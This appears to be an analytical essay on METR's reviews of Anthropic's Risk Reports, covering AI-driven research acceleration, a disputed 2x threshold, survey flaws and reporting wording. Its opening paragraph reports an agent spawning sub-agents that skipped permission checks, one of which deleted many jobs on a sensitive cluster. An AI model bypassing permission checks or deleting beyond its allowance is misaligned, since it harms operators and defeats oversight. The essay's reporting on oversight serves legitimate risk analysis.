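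Logging was also incomplete. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging or monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion led Anthropic to discover the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

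As a new precaution, several safety teams reviewed Model 2 before employees could use it widely, and Anthropic first made it available through an internal interface with stronger controls for blocking dangerous actions. 机器之心 notes that such a review is shorter than a full assessment and often examines a model that is still in training. The review checks for harmful behavior, so a well-behaved model would pass even if it greatly accelerated research.

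The planned protections have the same limitation. They could stop a thief from taking a powerful model or reveal that a model was sabotaging its successor, but they would not give regulators more time to react to faster progress or prevent a company or government from using a large lead to gain power. Thezvi makes this objection and concludes that the protections would be inadequate even if Anthropic completed all of them. The limitation matters less for the July models than it will later, because Anthropic argues that those models were not yet capable enough to need the protections.

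### The rating

Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low" but was less confident in that rating than before. 机器之心 links the drop in confidence to saturated tests, which no longer measured gains in the models' abilities, and to the lag in Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic gave no probability for "low", and thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates it from "very low" or "medium".

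*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the rating for automated-research risk unchanged from the previous Risk Report. But Axios reported that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

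## Where did METR agree with Anthropic, where did it disagree, and what did it ask for?

METR accepted Anthropic's rating, writing that catastrophic risks from the July 15th models "were low", but it also considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. METR objected to Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

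Anthropic had acknowledged in its private report that it might already have passed a factor of two, which narrows its dispute with METR. They disagree mostly about how to report an estimate so close to a warning threshold, and how sure a company should be before it treats the threshold as crossed.

### Evidence for the low rating

METR had already tested Mythos 5, one of the main July 15th models, in June, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some research tasks (METR, 2026). The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and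 reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Occasional mistakes do more damage in a long project than in a short test. Suppose a project takes 50 decisions, each building on the ones before, and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. Working alone, it would finish without a mistake only about 22% of the time. A researcher who checks each decision can catch most of the mistakes and still leave nearly all the work to the model. So the weaknesses METR found are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace researchers, but poor evidence that it could not make them much faster.

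METR called the June evaluation preliminary. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR said that a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic provided that information in the autumn. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists what it received, including Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts of a future model's results.

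For Model 2, METR relied on Anthropic's test scores, records and staff. METR's June results for Mythos 5 only partly apply to Model 2, because Model 2 did considerably better on CoBench. Model 2 still scored well below what Anthropic considers the minimum for replacing its staff, but Anthropic built the test and chose that minimum.

The rating can also survive a doubled pace. Progress has to run well ahead of its old course before it produces the sudden advantage that Anthropic fears, and a recent doubling would not have had time to do that. In the Responsible Scaling Policy's example, the old pace is a ninefold gain per year. At double that pace, a company would pull ahead of its old course as follows:

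| Time at the doubled pace before July 15 | Lead over where the old pace would have left the company |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold |
| 9 months | 5.2-fold |

Nine months is a generous assumption because, in METR's later measurements, the faster trend begins in October 2025. The scenario that most worries Anthropic starts at a thousandfold gain in one year, about 111 times the gain at the ninefold pace. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold months before July and still been far from that scenario.

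However, a low rating goes out of date sooner when progress is fast. METR's verdict is in the past tense and covers only the July 15th models. Even in August, thezvi remarked that a one-month lag in a Risk Report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

### The public and private estimates

Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

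The private statements may look contradictory, but they fit together if the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the central estimate was 1.97 and its errors follow a bell curve. A typical error of 10% means that the true figure is within 10% of the estimate about two times in three. The chance that the true figure is above two then depends on the size of the typical error and on whether the estimate is more likely to be too high:

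| Typical error | Chance of exceeding 2 if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low | Chance of exceeding 2 if the estimate is 65% likely to be too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 16% |
| 5% | 38% | 27% |
| 10% | 44% | 31% |
| 20% | 47% | 33% |

The 65% is invented, because Anthropic said only "more likely", but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Unless Anthropic could measure its acceleration to within a few percent, there was roughly a one-in-four to one-in-two chance that it had passed a factor of two. Measurement that precise wasn't possible. Even when METR measured the pace of progress in October, with more models to analyze, its main benchmark analysis gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

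On these assumptions, "not yet" was probably true and "plausible" was also a fair description. The private version included both. Someone who read only the public phrase would learn which answer Anthropic thought more likely, but not that the estimate was almost at the threshold or could easily be wrong.

Anthropic's public warning that it was less confident in its low rating is not enough, because a reader could attribute the lower confidence to tests that the models had outgrown rather than to an estimate almost exactly at the threshold.

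The difference may exist simply because Anthropic wanted a short answer to whether it had met the threshold and gave the likelier one. Confidentiality is another possible explanation, since competitors could learn from a precise figure how much Anthropic was gaining from its own models. But the statement that Anthropic might exceed a factor of two contains no technical detail, and it became public in November even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

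METR's conclusion was close to what Anthropic had written privately. Both said it was plausible that the line had been passed, and METR did not conclude that it was likely. METR disagreed most clearly with Anthropic's public wording.

### 1.97 and "roughly two"

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied the company's acceleration was 1.97. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the final results do. The final results here are the abilities of finished models, which reflect research done months earlier.

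If a hypothetical indicator used to rise by 3 points a quarter and now rises by 5.91, the acceleration factor is 1.97. The factor would reach the threshold of two if the recent rate were 6 points a quarter, which is only 1.5% higher. A small change in the dates of either period could easily change the factor by that much.

At twice the old pace, a company makes a year's worth of progress in six months. At 1.97 times the old pace, it takes about three days longer, which is too little to change anyone's plans for testing a model or writing a regulation.

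"Less than two", by contrast, covers situations that differ a great deal. Cotra's simple model gives a sense of how much. The last column below assumes that AI causes the whole speedup and that better methods originally supplied between half and two-thirds of progress:

| Pace compared with the old one | Time needed for a year's worth of old progress | How many times more productive researchers must be |
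|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9.2 months | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 3.1 to 4 |
| 1.97 | 6.1 months | 6 to 8.6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 6.3 to 9 |

A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 would think researchers gain roughly half as much from AI as a factor of 1.97 implies. "Roughly two" would have prevented that mistake. It would also have been more honest about the precision, since the second decimal place in 1.97 comes from the arithmetic and doesn't reflect how accurately anyone can measure a company's progress.

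Anthropic has a reasonable defense. A threshold has to be somewhere, and 1.97 is below two. If 1.97 counted as two, someone could make the same argument for 1.94 and then for 1.9, until the threshold meant nothing. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and its use of "yet" at least hints that it was approaching the threshold.

This defense justifies how Anthropic applied the rule better than it justifies how Anthropic described the evidence. Anthropic could have reported that AI had roughly doubled the speed of its work and then explained why it did not consider the threshold met. Readers could have judged that explanation themselves, and the threshold would not have changed.

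### Whether the models had crossed the threshold

It is unclear how much weight METR's calculation deserves, because it relies on one indicator. If Anthropic tracks several indicators and the others point to a slower pace, the one that gives 1.97 could be an outlier. That is less likely because Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, but this estimate doesn't independently confirm METR's figure, which came from the same private report.

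Lag would make the true July figure higher than the estimate, because a six-month average mostly reflects the pace about three months earlier. If the average is 1.97 and the factor has been rising by 0.02 a month, the current factor is about 2.03. The estimate is so close to the threshold that even a slow rise is enough to cross it. Anthropic had acknowledged this problem, and may have already accounted for it when judging that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

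The case for a crossing is weaker if much of the speedup came from something other than AI. In its October assessment, METR judged that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, but July falls between those dates.

If the July pace was 1.97 times the old pace, and would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then AI would account for 79% of the increase. That is easily "a substantial part", but AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.64. Anthropic would be just short of the threshold on Cotra's reading of the policy, which compares current progress with the past, and well short on the literal reading, which also requires twice the progress Anthropic would have made without AI. METR's "plausible" is much easier to defend on Cotra's reading.

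The benchmark evidence available by July did not clearly favor a crossing either. In June, METR had found its results for Mythos 5 consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported that view. An on-trend result does not rule out acceleration, because the trend may have become steeper. If a company's index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 20, a model that gains 5 points in three months is on the new trend.

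Whether AECI shows faster progress depends on where the new trend begins, and measured from Mythos Preview onward, progress looks no faster than usual. By the scores 新智元 reported, Model 2 was 3.9 points above Mythos Preview. Thezvi treated 1.5 points as about a month of progress, so 3.9 points would be about 2.6 months' worth. Anthropic had Model 2 by mid-July, roughly three months after it introduced Mythos Preview in April.

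Starting the measurement earlier includes the jump to Mythos Preview and gives a higher factor. Neither starting point is obviously right, because starting at Mythos Preview leaves out what may have been the first result of faster research, while starting before it could treat one lucky advance as a lasting trend. In July there were too few models after the jump to settle the question using AECI, so the leading indicators became more important.

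The policy's wording partly supports METR's view, because Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling to meet the test. A company whose best estimate is just below two, and whose models keep taking on more of its research, has good reason to expect to reach two soon. Forecasts such as the ones Anthropic showed METR are directly relevant to this part of the test.

But "expect" needs a time limit. Otherwise, a company would cross the threshold as soon as it believed AI would someday double its pace, which many people at Anthropic presumably believed years ago. A sensible limit might be the next model or the next few months. With that limit, an estimate of 1.97 would have been hard to distinguish from a crossing if it was still rising, but would not have been a crossing if it had stopped.

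Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected AI research to accelerate substantially. This makes METR's conclusion somewhat more credible, because the team did not start the work looking to confirm an acceleration.

The policy lets Anthropic judge how much certainty an early warning needs, so METR's finding that a crossing was plausible does not mean that Anthropic broke its own rule. A company that declares a crossing only when one is more likely than not could reasonably have decided not to declare one in July.

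There is a good case for the lower standard because Anthropic describes the threshold as a potential early warning, and a warning can be useful even if it is often false. Suppose the chance that the threshold had been crossed was one in three. Treating it as crossed would be a false alarm two times in three, but would still be the better choice if missing a real crossing were more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The case is weaker if declaring a crossing triggers expensive measures that are hard to reverse.

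### What METR asked for

The request for "roughly two" is small, but it changes what a Risk Report has to convey. "Not met" may be most of what readers need to know until a company is close to a threshold, when they need the estimate and a sense of how wrong it could be. Anthropic had already included both in its private report and could have published them.

Anthropic's later comments fit METR's wording better than Anthropic's own. After METR published its findings, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said many of them matched McCandlish's own conclusions. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". If the speedup is that uncertain, a statement that it is below a factor of two needs a similar warning.

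The request also follows from METR's recommendation in May that Anthropic report more evidence that could serve as leading indicators of AI progress. By August, Anthropic had an indicator from which METR could calculate an acceleration factor, but METR took the underlying figures from the private report. METR therefore had better information about how close Anthropic was to its threshold, but the public's information had not improved as much.

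METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, although it had said in June that more tests would make it more confident in its judgment of Mythos 5. This was reasonable for assessing the threshold, because testing Model 2 would not have shown how quickly Anthropic was improving its models or how much of the improvement came from AI. Company records and interviews are better evidence about both. Direct tests would have been more useful for assessing the low risk rating, because they could have shown whether Model 2 still made the mistakes that kept Mythos 5 from running a long research project alone.

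## How does this review compare with METR's review of the February 2026 report?

In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". By its November review, METR had much better evidence and still agreed that the risk was low, but it doubted that the models were below the threshold.

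### The case in February

In February, Anthropic argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, so it was still far from automating all of the company's AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and concluded that the model could not automate research in any field where that would be dangerous.

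By then, Anthropic's tests gave this argument little support. Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but it came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal sets of AI research problems. For another set, the designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

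Anthropic also looked for signs of acceleration by estimating how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work). Staff said the model could not manage vague week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities. They estimated that it made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with a median of 2.

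### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR based its verdict largely on evidence from outside the February report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that with only Anthropic's published evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

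Anthropic had also privately sent METR more information, including benchmark index results and examples of the model's mistakes. This made METR think the risk was lower, but METR still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

METR graded each flaw as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for flaws likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical flaws, but said it would probably have called some of them critical if it had lacked other evidence and Anthropic had been unable to supply enough.

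### Problems with the survey

The answer options were too coarse to support a rating of "very low". The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the question accurately, because people in its own trials had estimated AI's effect on their work poorly. In its early-2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had added 19%. Predicting what a model could do after three months of better scaffolding is even harder, especially for people who have barely used the model.

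Anthropic's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a safety level that called for stronger protections. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, but rated the problem as minor.

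Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they meant, then reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of these exchanges and saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But asking only one side to reconsider can bias a result even without pressure. If some of the other eleven had chosen "unlikely" because they misread the question, Anthropic would not have found out.

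One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it still counted the missing answer as a no in its claim about "none of the participants". METR said it would be more accurate to report that one person had not directly answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

With 16 people, each answer is worth 6.25 percentage points. The last column of this table estimates how many of the wider staff could disagree with "unlikely", using a 95% upper limit and assuming that the 16 were a random sample:

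| How to count the answers | Share not answering "unlikely" | Upper limit for the wider staff |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counted as "unlikely" (0 of 16) | 0% | 17% |
| Missing answer left out (0 of 15) | 0% | 18% |
| Missing answer counted against "unlikely" (1 of 16) | 6% | 26% |
| Everyone's first answer (5 of 16) | 31% | 55% |

Leaving out the missing answer barely changes the estimate, while counting it as disagreement with "unlikely" raises the upper limit on the share of staff who disagree from about a sixth to about a quarter. The follow-ups make a much larger difference, since the first answers alone did not rule out that half the staff disagreed. METR nevertheless rated the follow-ups as a minor issue and the miscount as a significant one, which makes sense if it was grading the miscount as an inaccurate statement rather than by its effect on the result.

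The productivity estimates were just as sensitive to single answers. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's figure of a 152% average gain, which means about 2.5 times normal output. If all 16 people gave an estimate, leaving out the one who said 8 times would reduce the average to about 2.2 times.

### Problems with the argument

Even a perfect survey would not have ruled out rapid progress without full automation, because Anthropic had asked only whether the model could replace people. METR's example was AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while people choose the overall direction.

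Anthropic's February definition of the danger already included dramatic acceleration of the work as well as full automation. But Anthropic argued only that its model could not fully automate the work, and concluded that the model met neither part of the definition.

The conclusion was probably still right for Opus 4.6. The median respondent reported a doubling of productivity, which in Cotra's model falls well short of doubling overall progress. The omission would matter much more for later models, because staff reported larger gains from them.

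METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for using AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was probably a correct assumption, but Anthropic's rating covered research in every field. If AI could automate weapons research before AI research, evidence about Anthropic's own staff would give no warning. METR suggested comparing AI with human experts in several fields, running controlled trials, or asking specialists who had tried to automate their work.

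### Why there are two versions

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The original examines the February report as it stood that day, and the updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR removed two complaints from the updated version. One was about the miscounted answer. The other was that Anthropic had asked staff to assume "modest" scaffolding improvements but left out "modest" when reporting the result. The omission made the finding sound slightly stronger, because it seemed to cover larger improvements too.

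METR recommends the original version, which gives its view of the report as METR received it. The original lists a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the main text of the updated version lists none. Both versions have an appendix on the differences, so Anthropic could correct its mistake without removing it from the record.

METR had used the same approach in March to review a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and, separately, a revised version that METR received on March 3.

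Anthropic could have vetoed the May review because the two organizations were still piloting the process, but it neither vetoed nor redacted any of it. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future reviews, and in November it described only a right to redact.

### What Anthropic changed by August

METR's May recommendations were mostly about the survey, but it also asked for other evidence that could serve as leading indicators. The table includes the two gaps in Anthropic's argument as well:

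| What METR wanted | What Anthropic had done by August |
|---|---|
| More people in the survey | Barely adopted: 18 instead of 16 |
| Finer answers, such as "<1% chance", or a free choice of percentage | Not adopted in the reported result, which is a count of yes answers |
| More leading indicators | Partly adopted: METR received detailed figures, but the public did not |
| An argument that covers acceleration without full automation | Adopted |
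| An argument for AI research as an early proxy | Partly adopted: Anthropic gathered some evidence on other fields |

METR had also asked Anthropic to use neutral wording and to describe how much access respondents had to the model and for how long. Readers can't judge the wording or the access from a count of answers alone.

In August, Anthropic used a survey in which one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague. That survey was too early to reflect METR's published advice. *Autonomy Threat Models* lists an 18-person survey among the evidence for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25, but it did not publish its recommendations until May.

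Asking 18 people instead of 16 hardly helps. If all 18 had given the same answer, the upper limit on the share of staff who disagreed would have fallen from 17% to 15%. Anthropic would need the same answer from about 300 people to bring it down to 1%, and even then it would know only what its staff believed, not whether they were right. Reporting the one yes was still better than February's "none", because it showed that the staff did not all agree.

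Anthropic did more to fix the argument. With CoBench, it no longer relied mainly on the survey to show that AI could not replace its staff. It also addressed the pace of progress directly. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic showed that its models' capabilities were growing superlinearly (by more in each period), but not fast enough to meet its definition of a doubling. In February, it had called progress relatively steady.

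METR had suggested that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms or its spending on research inputs. By the autumn, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR had received data on training compute in each domain and metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (two stages of building a model). This information is close to what METR had suggested, but Anthropic shared it under the access agreement and did not put it in the public Risk Report.

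Anthropic's evidence on other fields was a start on the comparison METR wanted, but was too limited to establish that AI research would always come first.

### From weak evidence to a disputed threshold

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk by one step between the two reports, from "very low" in the February table to "low" in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* may have treated the rating as unchanged because the February text also calls the risk "low for the time being". Axios reported that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, but not as low as in the previous report. In November, METR therefore agreed with a weaker claim than the one it had accepted in May.

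METR also had to rely on different evidence. In May, months of public use had helped confirm that Opus 4.6 was not automating dangerous research. Anthropic never released Model 2, so METR had no such check on the most capable model in the August report.

The later dispute about the threshold has a precedent in the May review. METR assessed five of Anthropic's main claims and agreed with four, including that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. It was unsure whether this was enough to consider the risk low, which was the fifth claim. METR could not say how much AI might speed up research without replacing researchers, and Anthropic had barely addressed the question. By November, METR had an estimate of the speedup based on Anthropic's figures, and it was too close to a factor of two for METR to agree that the models were below the threshold.

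## What does evidence gathered after July 2026 say about the speedup?

METR's October assessment concluded, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. The assessment covers the whole year to October, so it is only indirect evidence about the models Anthropic had in July.

### How METR measured the pace

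METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

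The main measurement compares how fast scores rose on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, between a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025 and the year that followed. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the baseline pace, Anthropic's progress that year would have taken about 23 months (18 to 34 across the interval).

The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among tasks. When METR varied that assumption, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

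An invented test shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose a company's models improve from 27% to 50% on it. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the formula behind the invented index used earlier gives a gain of 10 points. Now suppose half the tasks are two units easier than that shared level and half are two units harder. The same improvement requires a gain of about 19 points, because the easy and hard tasks are so far apart in difficulty. If only recent models make progress on this test, the second assumption nearly doubles the recent slope without changing the earlier one.

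METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the later rise is an artifact, the lower figure is closer to the truth, and Anthropic is well short of a doubling. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

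METR based its overall judgment on AECI and other evidence, some of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team thought a doubling on well-specified tasks was likely, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. The 1.3 figure is outside the confidence interval, so METR evidently considered values beyond the interval possible.

### A slow baseline

A factor of 1.9 could mean that Anthropic is moving unusually fast now or that it was moving unusually slowly before. If its normal pace was 20% faster than the pace METR measured for the baseline period, the factor drops to about 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

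Progress across the industry was fast during METR's baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's baseline begins a month before that acceleration, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period. This roughly fits the Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for a fast baseline. But the same period could have been slow for Anthropic, in which case some of its later acceleration could be catching up.

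A doubled slope after October 2025 is not in itself evidence that AI caused the speedup, because the pace of progress also nearly doubled in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress.

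### One jump or a steeper trend?

Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's old trend when it appeared in April 2026. A single advance could have lifted Anthropic's models to a higher level, after which they went on improving at the usual rate. Such a jump looks the same as a doubled pace at first, and the two separate only as more models arrive. Suppose an invented index used to rise by one point a month:

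| Invented explanation | Lead over the old trend in April 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump of 6 points in April | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pace doubled from October 2025 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

By July, the explanations differ by only 3 points, and an error in one model's score could hide much of that difference. By October, the difference is twice as large, and more models are available to measure it.

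METR answers this objection by saying that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that the public models alone could still be explained by a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models make that explanation untenable. METR's wording is safer because the evidence comes from few models and the baseline may still have been slow.

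Anthropic's April estimates are a rough check on whether the change is lasting. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure mostly reflects the effect of a single jump over a short period. The lower figure has a starting point close to METR's, and METR got nearly the same factor half a year later. If there had been only a jump, the factor should have shrunk, as in the invented example, where it falls from 2 in April to 1.5 by October. The comparison is imperfect because the two analyses may differ in more than their dates, but it favors a lasting change.

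### Progress on well-specified tasks

METR limits its conclusion to the well-specified tasks that AECI measures, and considers the connection to broader, real-world ability uncertain. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is about overall capabilities, so even if a doubling on AECI were certain, it would not quite establish that Anthropic had met the threshold.

The gap could matter a lot in research, because METR found in June that Mythos 5's weaknesses included poor judgment in open-ended work. If judgment improves more slowly than execution, AECI overestimates how quickly models are becoming able to do research by themselves.

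Some of METR's tests are meant to measure this kind of work. In its September evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used one called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. It also used a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public AI research competition, and a test of conceptual reasoning. But these supplemented the main evidence, which was scores on 212 benchmarks and other information from Anthropic. A few tests of one model also can't measure a pace, which would require running the same open-ended tasks on a series of older models. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the newest models didn't solve them all.

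Benchmarks already have that problem. METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated. If a 100-question test alone determined a model's score on the invented index, going from 50 correct answers to 51 would add about 0.4 points, while going from 98 to 99 would add 7. Near the maximum, one ambiguous question can change the score by as much as several months of real progress would.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used METR's own evaluations of public models. It found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks, but it is less useful for deciding whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, since it leaves out the internal models that made a lasting change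 look more plausible.

### Separating AI from other causes

A cause can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Anthropic has used more computing power to train each generation of models, but if that power tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it contributed equally to the rate of progress in both periods. METR had the training compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

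Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another credited AI, saying people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Both could be right about their own teams. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

In Cotra's simple model, if there were twice as many researchers as earlier growth would have produced, progress would be 21% to 28% faster, the same gain as from doubling researchers' productivity. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the 90% increase METR measured. The extra researchers would contribute less in practice because large teams are less efficient, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this much acceleration by hiring any number of people.

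METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% estimate is subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind it.

It is also easy to misread. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18. The next table does the same for METR's other figures:

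| Pace compared with the old one | Pace without AI, if AI's share is 80% | How many times AI multiplies the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On a literal reading of Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met only if AI doubles the pace Anthropic would otherwise have had. With AI accounting for 80% of the speedup, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical pace. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure that high, but its central estimate is far lower. If doubling the historical pace is enough, METR's estimate is about at the threshold, and AI's share is easily large enough to count as a substantial part of the speedup.

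The 80% figure also applies to the acceleration in October 2026, whereas the 1.9 figure describes the whole year. AI's share was lower in late 2025, so AI must have caused less than 80% of the year's extra progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that even the October share is too high because it does not account for extra computing power used for experiments rather than training. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy enough computing power to test them. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this power brings AI's share below half.

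The argument uses the full version of Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experimental compute. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and Anthropic also quadruples its experimental compute. Methods then improve four times as fast. The extra labor alone would make them improve 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives labor 55%. AI is therefore credited with 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%.

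Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the company may not have been able to get enough chips to keep up with its researchers. The division of credit is also debatable. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI caused that part of the speedup too, at least indirectly. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for working out what would slow progress down, because a regulator can limit computing power. The dispute makes little difference to whether AI's contribution is substantial under Anthropic's threshold, since 44% would probably qualify too.

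The policy's last requirement is that the trend will probably lead to further acceleration. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But so far AI has mainly accelerated research by helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" there. If further acceleration depends on that kind of autonomy, these early signs are important, but they aren't enough to predict how soon it will come.

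### What the 12-fold figure means

The 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported is the average from informal polls on the company's Slack in October. Staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work, and METR treated the average as very loose evidence.

In Cotra's model, an uplift of 12 makes research about 3.5 times as fast and capability progress only 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. If discoveries get harder to find, capability progress would be closer to 2 times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, even if every vote was accurate.

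This agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because some of the extra work, like some of the extra code, may be worth little. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR said there were reasons to doubt that even this was real. Those workers used weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October, so their answers don't show how large Anthropic's gain was.

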